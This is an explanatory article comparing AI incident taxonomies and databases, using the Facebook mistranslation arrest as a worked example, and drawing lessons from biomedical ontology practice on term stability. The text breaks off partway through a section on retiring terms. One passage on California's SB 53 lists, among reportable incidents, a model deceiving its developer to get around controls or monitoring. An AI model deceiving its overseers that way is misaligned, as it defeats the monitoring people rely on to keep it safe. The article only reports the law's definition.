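# Keeping taxonomies of AI incidents and harms consistent: lessons from biomedical ontologies

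## What are taxonomies of AI incidents, and how do they drift and fragment?

A taxonomy of AI incidents is a set of named categories, usually in a hierarchy, for classifying records of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Several public databases collect such records, mostly from news reports, and their maintainers sort them by the kind of harm, the cause of the failure or the type of system. People can then count, for example, how many incidents last year involved discrimination or self-driving cars. These counts can be wrong because of drift, in which a category's meaning changes over the years, so that old and new records under the same name are no longer alike. They can also be wrong because of fragmentation, in which several taxonomies classify the same kinds of incidents with categories that do not match. Biologists have worked on both problems since the late 1990s,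 when they began to label the genes of different species with one shared vocabulary.

### One incident and its labels

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. The police questioned him for several hours, and Facebook later apologised.

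The arrest is now Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI incidents. The Partnership on AI opened it to users in November 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now maintains it. The database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its editors count as an incident any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard that definition can be to apply.

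The AI Incident Database's record, *Incident 72*, gives the date, the alleged developer and deployer (Facebook), the people affected, the names of two editors and links to 26 reports. One of the reports opens with a different event, a Kansas traffic stop in which a trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search the car. The record also has labels from four taxonomies. Each label is a term, meaning a category in a taxonomy, with a name, a definition and ideally an identifier (a permanent code that stays the same when the name changes). An annotation is the recorded judgement that a term applies to an incident, and an annotator, whom biologists usually call a curator, is the person or program that makes it.

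Very different annotators have classified Incident 72. McGregor (2021) acknowledged in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that a revolving group of Georgetown University students applied the first edition of the harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For the second edition, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) relies on experts in machine learning and AI safety. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* uses the arrest in Incident 72 as its worked example. Software assigned the terms from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which the record marks as "Machine-Classified".

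| Taxonomy | What the annotator had to decide | Answer for Incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Type of failure | Specification |
| CSET, first edition | Public-sector deployment | No |
| CSET, second edition | Special interest intangible harm | Yes |
| GMF | Goal of the system | Translation |
| GMF | Technical causes of the failure | Distributional Bias; Limited Training Data |
| MIT | Risk subdomain | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
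| MIT | Intent | Unintentional |

These answers are judgements, and some could have gone the other way. The "No" for public-sector deployment makes sense if the deployer is Facebook, a private company. But the definition is about whether the public sector was using the system, and the Israeli police made an arrest based on its output, so a second careful annotator might well have answered "Yes".

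The AIID hosts the taxonomies, but under the policy on its *List of taxonomies* page, the people or organisations who contributed each one remain responsible for it. The steward of a term, the person or body with authority to define, change and retire it, is therefore outside the database's editorial team. CSET is the steward of the CSET terms, and the AIID's *GMF* page names a single maintainer for GMF, Nikiforos Pittaras. Fewer terms have identifiers than stewards. "Specification" appears on the record as a word with no identifier. The MIT term is numbered 7.3, but that number gives its position in a list, as the third heading under the seventh domain, and would stop being a reliable identifier if anyone reordered the list.

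### Drift

Drift can distort a count, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 incidents a year fit a database's term "Privacy violation". At the start of year three, the steward adds a separate term for covert surveillance and narrows "Privacy violation" to leaks of personal data. That year brings the same 40 incidents as before, 25 leaks and 15 cases of surveillance, so the count for "Privacy violation" falls from 40 to 25 even though the incidents haven't changed.

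| Year | Incidents in the world | "Privacy violation" | "Covert surveillance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | no such term |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | no such term |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

A chart of "Privacy violation" shows a fall of 37.5 per cent, and a chart of "Covert surveillance" shows what looks like a new harm, even though nothing in the world has changed. If a privacy law came into force at the end of year two, its sponsors could credit it with a fall caused entirely by the steward's change to the taxonomy.

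A reader who knows about the split can add the two columns and get back to 40, but only if the two terms together cover exactly the incidents the old term did. If the new term also takes in 5 incidents a year that annotators used to file under "Workplace harm", the sum for year three is 45, which falsely suggests a rise. Somebody would have to reread the 80 old records to separate leaks from surveillance in the first two years.

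Drift is comparatively easy to detect when a written definition changes, because readers can compare the two versions, though the difference may be subtle. For example, both editions of the CSET taxonomy grade a system's autonomy. In the first, "Medium" autonomy means that the system makes a decision and a human oversees the resulting action. In the second, the highest grade covers any system that works without *simultaneous* human oversight. If software deletes posts immediately and a moderator checks the deletions the next morning, then on a fair reading it has medium autonomy in the first edition and the highest grade in the second.

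Annotators' habits can also shift while the definitions stay the same. In the second CSET edition, annotators record whether an incident involved an AI system, and are instructed to choose "maybe" when they find it difficult to tell AI from ordinary automation or a system of fixed rules. Each annotator decides how difficult the distinction must be to justify a "maybe", and may decide differently after a few hundred records. New annotators bring new habits, which matters when students come and go. Having two people classify each incident exposes disagreements between them, but it cannot reveal a shift that both have made together.

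Changes in technology cause a third kind of drift. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Its counts would no longer be informative, even if its definitions stayed the same and annotators applied them consistently. Revising the categories whenever the technology changes would fix this, but the new counts could not be compared with those from earlier years. The paper lists this dilemma among the field's unsolved problems.

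Pittaras and McGregor, who designed GMF, left its set of terms open so that annotators can create new ones as expert opinion develops. This keeps the vocabulary current with the technology, but it makes the absence of a term from an early record ambiguous. The term may not have applied, or nobody may have thought of it yet.

### Fragmentation

A taxonomy can diverge from its own past (drift) or from other taxonomies in use at the same time (fragmentation). Incident 72 is an example of fragmentation, because taxonomies differ on whether the mistranslation was a failure of robustness.

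The first CSET edition had three types of failure. "Specification" meant that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. "Robustness" meant that the system operated unsafely because of features or changes in its surroundings or inputs. "Assurance" meant that people could not adequately monitor or control the system. The annotator classified the arrest as "Specification", but in the MIT taxonomy it falls under "Lack of capability or robustness". A count of robustness failures would therefore include the arrest under MIT but not under CSET.

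Both answers are defensible. Facebook did not intend its software to turn a greeting into a threat, which fits "Specification". But the GMF note on the record suggests that the training data did not adequately represent the man's dialect of Arabic, which would make the caption an unfamiliar input and fit "Robustness".

Adding the two counts together would count twice every incident that both taxonomies class as a robustness failure, but Incident 72 only once. Even with the duplicates removed, the total would mix two definitions in unknown proportions. The MIT term also covers lack of capability, where a system was not good enough at its task, whether conditions were familiar or strange. CSET's three types have no separate place for such failures. Separating the two definitions would require the individual records, not just the totals.

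The taxonomies also differ in which incidents they treat as similar. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* is the Uber self-driving car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its MIT labels are identical to those of the Facebook arrest over a mistranslated greeting: the same domain and subdomain, AI as the cause, after deployment, and unintentional. The second CSET edition, however, marks the arrest "yes" and the fatal crash "no" for special interest intangible harm, a group of harms that includes violations of civil rights.

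The AIID's founders accepted this from the start. McGregor wrote in 2021 that the database offers no canonical account of an incident, because reasonable people will classify it differently, and he invited readers to contribute their own taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues also defend having several, since a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms answer different questions and a database can use both. That defence is sound, but it does not cover "Robustness" and "Lack of capability or robustness", which overlap on one question and give different answers. The taxonomies also have not covered the same incidents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF ones.

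### Who uses the counts

The most widely circulated figure is the yearly total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025 against 233 for 2024, a rise of 55 per cent. Our World in Data, a statistics website for general readers, republishes the series. Its page, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), warns that the numbers for past years keep changing as the database grows. The latest total is therefore provisional, and a comparison between two years depends on when it is made.

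Totals differ more between databases than between years. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reported the AIID's 362 incidents alongside a figure from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. That is about fourteen times the AIID's average of roughly 30 a month. Both counts are rising, which was the article's point, but they measure different things. The two bodies define an incident slightly differently, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD monitor also processes news in a four-day window, so one incident can become several entries when articles about it appear months or years apart.

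Even human editors have no natural unit for counting incidents. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or one for each family. "Incident" is the broadest term in any of these taxonomies, so any change in how editors apply it changes the count in every narrower category.

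Readers of finer counts may also assume the wrong definition. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, whose classifications come from a language-model pipeline, tags about half of all reported incidents as "intentionally caused". According to the AIID's gloss, MIT's "Intent" category concerns whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. A minister who saw only the figure might conclude that half of all AI harm is malicious and put the money into policing. The second CSET edition's definition is narrower: whether someone developed or deployed the AI in order to do the harm. The two definitions could yield quite different shares from the same incidents, and both would probably appear in a headline as "intentional".

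People now building new incident databases are the most exposed to these mistakes. Paeth and colleagues report that AIID editors have been advising companies and governments that want their own databases. The EU's AI Act also obliges companies to report serious incidents to national authorities. Each new database needs terms, and its builders can adopt existing ones or invent more.

### The Gene Ontology and the OBO Foundry

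Biologists faced that choice in the 1990s. Separate groups kept databases for the fruit fly, yeast, the mouse and other organisms, and each described what genes do in its own words. In July 1998, Michael Ashburner of the fruit-fly database FlyBase proposed a simple shared vocabulary at a workshop in Montreal. Smith recounts in *Biomedical Ontologies* that other participants dismissed the idea as naive. Representatives of the fly, yeast and mouse databases agreed to adopt it later in the hotel bar, founding the Gene Ontology Consortium.

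An ontology in this sense is a taxonomy whose terms also have formal definitions and stated relations that a computer can use. The Gene Ontology (GO) describes what genes do under three headings: the molecular function of a gene's product, the part of the cell where it acts, and the larger biological process it contributes to. One of its terms is "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" (identifier GO:0003700), which roughly means attaching to DNA and switching genes on or off. GO classifies this term as a subtype of "transcription regulator activity", so a program that searches for the broader term can also find genes labelled with the narrower one.

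AI taxonomies rarely have these features. Most taxonomies of AI risk have appeared only in research papers, not as linked, machine-readable data, according to the survey in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). Pittaras and McGregor call the three parts of GMF "ontologies", but they published each as a flat list of labels with short descriptions.

A gene annotation links one gene product to one GO term, much as an incident annotation links one event to one category of harm. It states that the product performs a particular function, based on recorded evidence such as a published experiment. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the ontology had nearly 40,000 terms, and curators had drawn more than 1.1 million experimentally supported annotations from over 185,000 papers. Biologists use these labels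 for counting, as readers of incident statistics do. In an enrichment analysis, a researcher takes a list of genes, such as those unusually active in a tumour, and tests whether any GO term occurs among them more often than expected by chance. Aleksander and colleagues warn that changes to the ontology can alter the result.

The Gene Ontology gave biologists a shared vocabulary for genes, but they still had to agree on how to describe everything else, such as anatomy, cells and diseases. Computer scientists in the 1990s tended to build a new ontology for each project. Smith, who has helped build several biomedical ontologies, writes that these ontologies proved useless once their creators moved on to the next one. Biomedicine risked the same problem as more groups followed the Gene Ontology's example. In the 2000s, developers formed the Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry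 to coordinate their work, so that researchers could combine data labelled with different groups' ontologies.

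## Which taxonomies do AI incident databases use, and where do they disagree?

AI incident databases have no counterpart to the OBO Foundry, and each of the main taxonomies comes from a different group. The taxonomies' lists of harms often conflict, and the databases also use different criteria for which events to record.

### The main taxonomies

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind the second edition of the CSET taxonomy, developed after CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 incidents. It defines an AI harm by four elements: someone or something that suffers, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The last element excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The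 fatal Uber crash in Arizona counts as an AI harm because the car's software did not reliably recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

The framework separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as bias or a violation of rights. Hoffmann and Frase made this distinction because annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on viewers disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress.

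The framework is a template whose users choose their own categories and definition of AI. CSET's version for the AIID has three categories of tangible harm: physical injury, financial loss and physical damage. Its three categories of intangible harm are detrimental content (such as misinformation and hate speech), differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to civil liberties, human rights or democratic norms. Privacy violations and psychological harm are missing, though Hoffmann and Frase say later editions may add such categories.

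GMF deals with the causes of incidents. An annotator picks labels from three linked lists, which cover the system's goal, its methods and the technical reasons it failed. News reports seldom include technical detail, so Pittaras and McGregor designed a procedure for inferring it. The annotator starts with the goal, which is usually obvious, then checks which methods were used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and infers likely causes from those. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential". In a pilot on 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential", and incidents had an average of 3.78 causes each. A count of GMF causes can therefore include many educated guesses and count one incident several times.

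The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as "Privacy & security" and "Misinformation". MIT researchers developed both to organise 1,725 risks they had extracted from 74 earlier frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. The AI Incident Tracker applies both taxonomies to 1,600 incidents from the AIID, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page.

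A list of possible risks is awkward to use for sorting past events. The domain taxonomy has subdomains for competition between AI developers and for the welfare of AI systems, which seldom produce a discrete incident that the news can report. In the causal taxonomy, timing hardly distinguishes incidents, because 958 of the 988 classified incidents on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page are listed as occurring after deployment. Sidhu and colleagues include the mismatch between categories of possible risks and records of real events among the field's open problems.

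The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another public collection based largely on media reports. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a harm taxonomy that a group of more than 25 volunteers developed from the repository's records. The taxonomy has nine harm types, divided into 69 specific harms, and annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. In nine rounds of testing, group members made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, and reworked definitions that had produced conflicting answers. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when the paper appeared.

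The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems has five dimensions, including economic context and the data the systems use. Its definition of an AI incident lists four groups of harm: injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) applies this definition to news stories. In 2025 the OECD used the same definition in a common reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark for incident reports across countries and industries.

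The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone. It had about 40 entries in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Its taxonomy sorts weaknesses by type (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development at which they arise. AVID also publishes a JSON schema, a formal template that lets programs read and check its records. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* rates the schema as AVID's main advantage over the other incident taxonomies, which are harder for software to combine or extend.

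| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Structure and size | Format | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | Harms, with context such as sector and autonomy | 3 tangible and 3 intangible categories | Annotation guide and informal schema | AIID |
| GMF | Goals, methods and technical causes | 3 flat, open-ended lists | Labels with short descriptions | AIID |
| MIT causal | Responsible entity, intent and timing | 3 fields with 3 options each | Spreadsheet | AIID; MIT tracker |
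| MIT domain | Area of risk | 7 domains; 23 subdomains in the AIID's copy, 24 according to Sidhu and colleagues | Spreadsheet | AIID; MIT tracker |
| AIAAIC | Harms, actual or potential | 9 types, 69 specific harms | Written definitions and a diagram | Designed for the AIAAIC Repository |
| OECD | Harms that make an event an incident | 4 groups | Written definition | AIM |
| AVID | Weaknesses in AI systems | 3 dimensions, by stage of development | JSON schema | AVID |

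### Different questions and rival answers

Sidhu and colleagues defend having separate taxonomies for causes and harms. They class GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy as taxonomies of causes, and CSET and the MIT domain taxonomy as taxonomies of harms. They worry more about conflicting definitions of an incident. A legal definition determines what a company must report, so countries with inconsistent definitions will eventually have to reconcile them.

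If enough incidents had both GMF labels for cause and CSET labels for harm, a researcher could study which technical faults most often lead to violations of rights, which isn't possible with either taxonomy alone.

MIT's domain taxonomy falls only partly on the harm side of this division. "Discrimination & toxicity" is a kind of harm, but "Malicious actors & misuse" describes who was at fault, and "AI system safety, failures & limitations" describes what went wrong. Judging by its totals, the AIID seems to assign each incident only one domain. If a fraudster used AI to spread false information, the annotator would have to choose between the harm (misinformation) and the culprit (a malicious actor).

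No MIT domain covers physical injury. Elaine Herzberg's death is classified under "Lack of capability or robustness", along with hundreds of failures that injured nobody, so a safety regulator could not tell from the domain counts how many incidents hurt or killed someone. CSET's taxonomy does record physical injury, so the regulator could get a usable answer there.

Even where two lists cover the same harms, they divide them differently. CSET's "detrimental content" includes hate speech and misinformation. MIT puts hate speech in the same domain as discrimination and gives misinformation its own domain. A CSET total for detrimental content therefore has no MIT equivalent.

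Sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) are another example. Hoffmann and Frase treat them as a harm to the victim's reputation and mental health, and the AIAAIC taxonomy has a type for each of those. MIT places humiliating or sexual imagery in subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which also covers plagiarism by students. The AIID's MIT page lists 193 incidents under this heading, and a reader could easily take them all for financial scams.

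Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine harm types with eight other taxonomies and marked which types each one covers. They marked CSET as not covering autonomy, psychological harm or reputational harm. They also marked the OECD as not covering environmental harm, probably because they used its older framework for classifying AI systems. The OECD's 2024 definition of an incident does name the environment. Both AIAAIC and CSET are marked as covering physical harm, but AIAAIC combines injury to people with damage to property in one type, while CSET counts them separately.

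The databases' basic records are also hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene compared the standard data fields of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and called their structures incompatible. The AIID had no field for the name of the AI application, its purpose or the sector affected. The AIAAIC Repository had no field for the people harmed or for a summary of the incident. Neither recorded the severity of an incident or its cause.

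This criticism is fair for the basic records, but it leaves out the taxonomies that the AIID hosts. GMF supplies causes and CSET supplies sectors, though only for annotated incidents. As a remedy, Agarwal and Nene propose a standard record of 30 fields, including severity, cause and eight types of harm. They also propose a new taxonomy for telecommunications, energy and other digital infrastructure. Shared fields would help, but unless the existing databases adopt them, the proposal adds another list of harms to the ones that already disagree.

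### MIT's severity scale

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also rates how severe each incident was, on a scale adapted from CSET's categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, in which a language model reads the AIID's reports and assigns the ratings. An earlier version of the tracker scored ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The current version has 13 types, the original ten plus psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

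The MIT tracker takes its harm categories from CSET, but not its severity scoring. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for future work. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the first CSET edition had a severity scale, but it gave each incident one overall rating, and a near miss could score as high as an actual disaster. The MIT tracker rates each type of harm separately. Its "negligible" rating also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so many "negligible" privacy ratings do not mean that there were many small privacy violations.

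The adaptation makes psychological harm particularly hard to track over time. The first CSET edition recorded it in 18 of its 100 incidents, the second has no category for it, and MIT has added one to its version. A researcher who treated all three as "CSET data" would see psychological harm disappear from the data and then return.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published another scale for experts rating risks, and credits both CSET and Mylius. Its top level for loss of life starts above one million deaths. The top level in the first CSET edition, "Critical", required only that an incident killed or nearly killed "many" people. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, could reach the top level on the CSET scale but would fall far short of it on MIT FutureTech's. Both scales have five levels, so anyone who compared the scores without reading the definitions could easily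 miss the difference.

### What counts as an incident

Hoffmann and Frase imagine a self-driving car that misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. It might hit a pedestrian, miss one who jumps out of the way, or cross an empty junction. They count all three outcomes as AI harms. The collision is a harm event, the narrow escape is a near miss, and the empty junction is a harm issue because the same fault could hurt someone later.

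If a car ran a red light, the AIID would accept a collision or a narrow escape, since its definition includes near harm, but whether it would accept a case where the junction was empty is debatable. The OECD would class the collision as an incident and the other two outcomes as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts potential harm, but its definition requires a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Running a red light at an empty junction would probably not meet that definition.

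Near misses are useful warnings, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically. A database can include near misses without distorting its count of actual harm if it labels them. The OECD does this by separating hazards from incidents. The second CSET edition makes the distinction only for tangible harm, because news reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether an intangible harm occurred or only could have.

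The databases also differ on how directly AI must be involved. The AIAAIC Repository lists smog from the gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene consider the entry a mistake because no AI application produced the smog. Hoffmann and Frase's framework would exclude it too, since the harm did not come from an AI system's behaviour. But the entry is defensible under the OECD's definition, which includes environmental harm that the development or use of AI causes indirectly, and MIT's taxonomy has a subdomain for environmental damage from data centres.

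Agarwal and Nene also doubt that a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft fits the OECD's definition of an incident. They cite a 2023 OECD paper, but the definition the OECD published in 2024 explicitly includes breaches of intellectual property rights.

The taxonomies also differ on what counts as AI. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included an adjustment for race, which understated the risk to Black patients. CSET excludes this case because the formula does not meet its definition of an AI system. The AIAAIC taxonomy covers harm from algorithms and automation as well as AI, so the formula would qualify there.

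The laws that require companies to report incidents cover less than any of these databases. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" much as the OECD does, but sets higher thresholds. For example, harm to health or property must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. Infringements of the EU's fundamental-rights rules also count. The definition covers harm that has happened, not near misses. The company has two days to report a serious infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death, and 15 days in other cases.

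California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". It applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
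- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The deception clause does not require harm, although it exempts deception during tests meant to provoke it. A developer in California may therefore have to report a model that evaded monitoring without hurting anyone, but not the theft of a model's weights if no death or injury resulted. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

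New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its own threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or one billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's term and definition instead. This removed one of the conflicts that Sidhu and colleagues describe, at least between the two states. None of the three laws defines the general term "incident".

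The law is still changing. Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect in July 2026, before some of the Act's obligations applied, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. But these laws may add little to the public record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that the EU does not have to combine or publish the reports it receives, and that the two American laws do not require public disclosure.

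### Why the totals differ

The same paper, published in 2026, counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 hazards. Both databases have grown since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, though the highest number is not necessarily the total. In November the OECD monitor showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, which is not comparable with the earlier 9,218 because that figure excluded hazards.

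In the paper's figures, the OECD monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AIID. The paper does not calculate how much of this gap comes from different definitions and how much from different ways of finding incidents, but the evidence strongly suggests that it comes mainly from how incidents are found. The AIID counts near misses as incidents while the OECD classes them as hazards, which by itself should make the OECD's total smaller.

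The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives an idea of how much a stricter definition can change a count. It shows the same annotated incidents twice, first all of them, then only those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. An incident can belong to more than one sector.

CSET's stricter definition removes about a third of the entries overall, but the share varies by sector. The number of incidents falls from 82 to 59 in information and communication, from 15 to 6 in education, and only from 16 to 14 in law enforcement. Some sectors also change rank. Arts and entertainment has more incidents than transport in the full set (35 against 28) but fewer under CSET's definition (19 against 21). CSET's definition differs from the OECD's, but removing about a third of the entries is far too small a change to produce a sixfold gap.

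The OECD monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service and uses language models to select the ones that describe incidents, whereas the AIID depends on volunteers and human editors. Of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, who mostly sent articles they had come across in their ordinary reading. The AIID must therefore miss many incidents that an automated search would find.

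Besides the duplicates that its four-day window creates, the OECD's method inflates its total by letting through articles about general trends rather than specific events. The paper tested both databases with a question about chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. For 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after duplicates and trend stories were removed. The AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases.

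This was one topic, and lawsuits over suicides attract unusually persistent press coverage, so merging duplicates would probably remove a smaller share of the rest of the OECD's 9,218 incidents. Still, most of the gap, and possibly all of it, seems to come from sourcing, because the OECD collects too many entries per event and the other database misses some events.

The AIAAIC Repository is between the other two databases in size, with more than 2,200 incidents according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. Definitions may matter more here, because the repository also accepts harm from algorithms and automation that do not involve AI. In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase noticed that its totals differed substantially from the AIID's. They suspected that definitions and collection methods both contributed, and warned that analysts might be unable to tell which was responsible.

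## How do biomedical ontologies change a term without breaking old data?

Editors of biomedical ontologies may change a term's name or reword its definition, but they may not change what it means. If the meaning has to change, they create a new term and retire the old one. The old term stays on record so that people can still interpret the annotations that use it.

In the invented privacy example, this rule would have prevented the false fall from 40 incidents to 25. The steward would have had to retire "Privacy violation" and create one new term for leaks and another for covert surveillance. A chart would then show one line ending after year two and two new lines starting, so readers would not mistake the change for the effect of a privacy law. Someone would still have to reread the old records.

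### Permanent meanings and meaningless identifiers

Biomedical ontologies keep a concept's meaning fixed once the concept exists, though its name may change and editors may mark it as inactive. This rule, called "concept permanence", comes from medical records. *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) includes it among twelve requirements for the vocabularies that hospitals use to code diagnoses and findings.

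Cimino gives the example of "non-A-non-B hepatitis", a diagnosis used before virologists identified hepatitis C. Editors should not rename the old term "Hepatitis C", because the two are not exact synonyms, and a patient who received the old diagnosis in 1980 may have had something else. They cannot delete the term either, because old records use it. But they can rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when they add a term for the percutaneous kind, since Cimino takes the old term to have always meant the implanted device. If some doctors had recorded percutaneous pacemakers under the old name, the new name would be wrong for those patients.

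A term's name can change, so Cimino recommended giving each term a fixed identifier that carries no meaning. Many vocabularies instead used codes that showed a term's place in the hierarchy, with 1280 under 1200 and 1200 under 1000. Such a code becomes wrong when an editor moves the term. It also allows only ten terms at each level, and it cannot represent a term with two parents, such as hepatorenal syndrome, which involves both the liver and the kidneys. MIT's "7.3" is such a code. OBO identifiers combine a prefix for the ontology with an arbitrary number, as in GO:0003700, and each one forms part of a permanent web address. In 2026 the OBO Foundry tightened its rules so that a term's address must lead to a page about that term, according to its tenth newsletter (2026).

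Cimino also objected to catch-all terms labelled "not elsewhere classified", because their meaning depends on what else is in the vocabulary. "Hepatitis, not elsewhere classified" would exclude every type of hepatitis that has its own term, so it would become narrower each time an editor added one, even if nobody changed its definition. Cimino called this "semantic drift". "Non-A-non-B hepatitis" avoids the problem because it always excludes the same two diseases.

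Adding a term can make old records harder to find even without a catch-all. Suppose doctors record a case as "Pneumonia" with the modifier "Left Lower Lobe", and editors later add a single term for pneumonia in that lobe. A search for the new term will miss the earlier cases, even though no existing term has changed its meaning. Cimino's remedy was to give terms formal definitions. If the new term's definition links it to "Pneumonia" and "Left Lower Lobe", a program can detect that the two ways of recording the disease are equivalent.

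The list is still influential. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (2026) describes the twelve requirements as foundational for clinical terminologies. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, part of its training material for editors, explains how SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records, meets each one.

### When a definition may change

The OBO Foundry adopted concept permanence as a numbered principle only in 2025, when it approved principle 19, *Stability of Term Meaning*. Under this principle, editors may correct the grammar of a definition or make it clearer. If an edit would substantially change the term's "referents", the things in the world that it denotes, they must create a new term with its own identifier and definition.

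Finding more examples of something does not change a term's meaning. The principle's example is "phosphoprotein", which means a protein with at least one phosphorylated residue (an amino acid with a phosphate group attached). If a study discovered 2,000 more of these proteins, editors would not need to replace the term.

Smith had earlier argued that medical vocabularies should represent kinds of things that exist in reality rather than concepts. Cimino replied in *In defense of the Desiderata* that they need to represent both. The two views differ most clearly when something turns out not to exist. Both keep the old term on record, but Cimino's rule protects the concept's meaning regardless, while principle 19 treats the lack of any referent as a reason to consider retiring the term.

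Principle 19 leaves editors a good deal of discretion. They decide case by case whether a change is minor, although they must take users' feedback into account. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025), which appeared shortly before the Foundry approved the principle, said that editors had no clear guidelines on when to retire a term. The principle now gives some grounds, including a lack of referents and a definition that misses what its developers intended or is too vague, too restrictive or too often misunderstood. But careful editors could still disagree about how often a definition must be misunderstood to justify retiring the term.

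### How editors retire a term

Biologists call retiring a term "obsoletion". Principle 19 illustrates it with entry OBI:0001574 from the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations (OBI), which describes experiments. The entry is for a laboratory test of how molecules bind to MHC, a group of proteins that display fragments of other proteins to the immune system. The test uses MHC from broken-up cells and detects binding by radioactivity.

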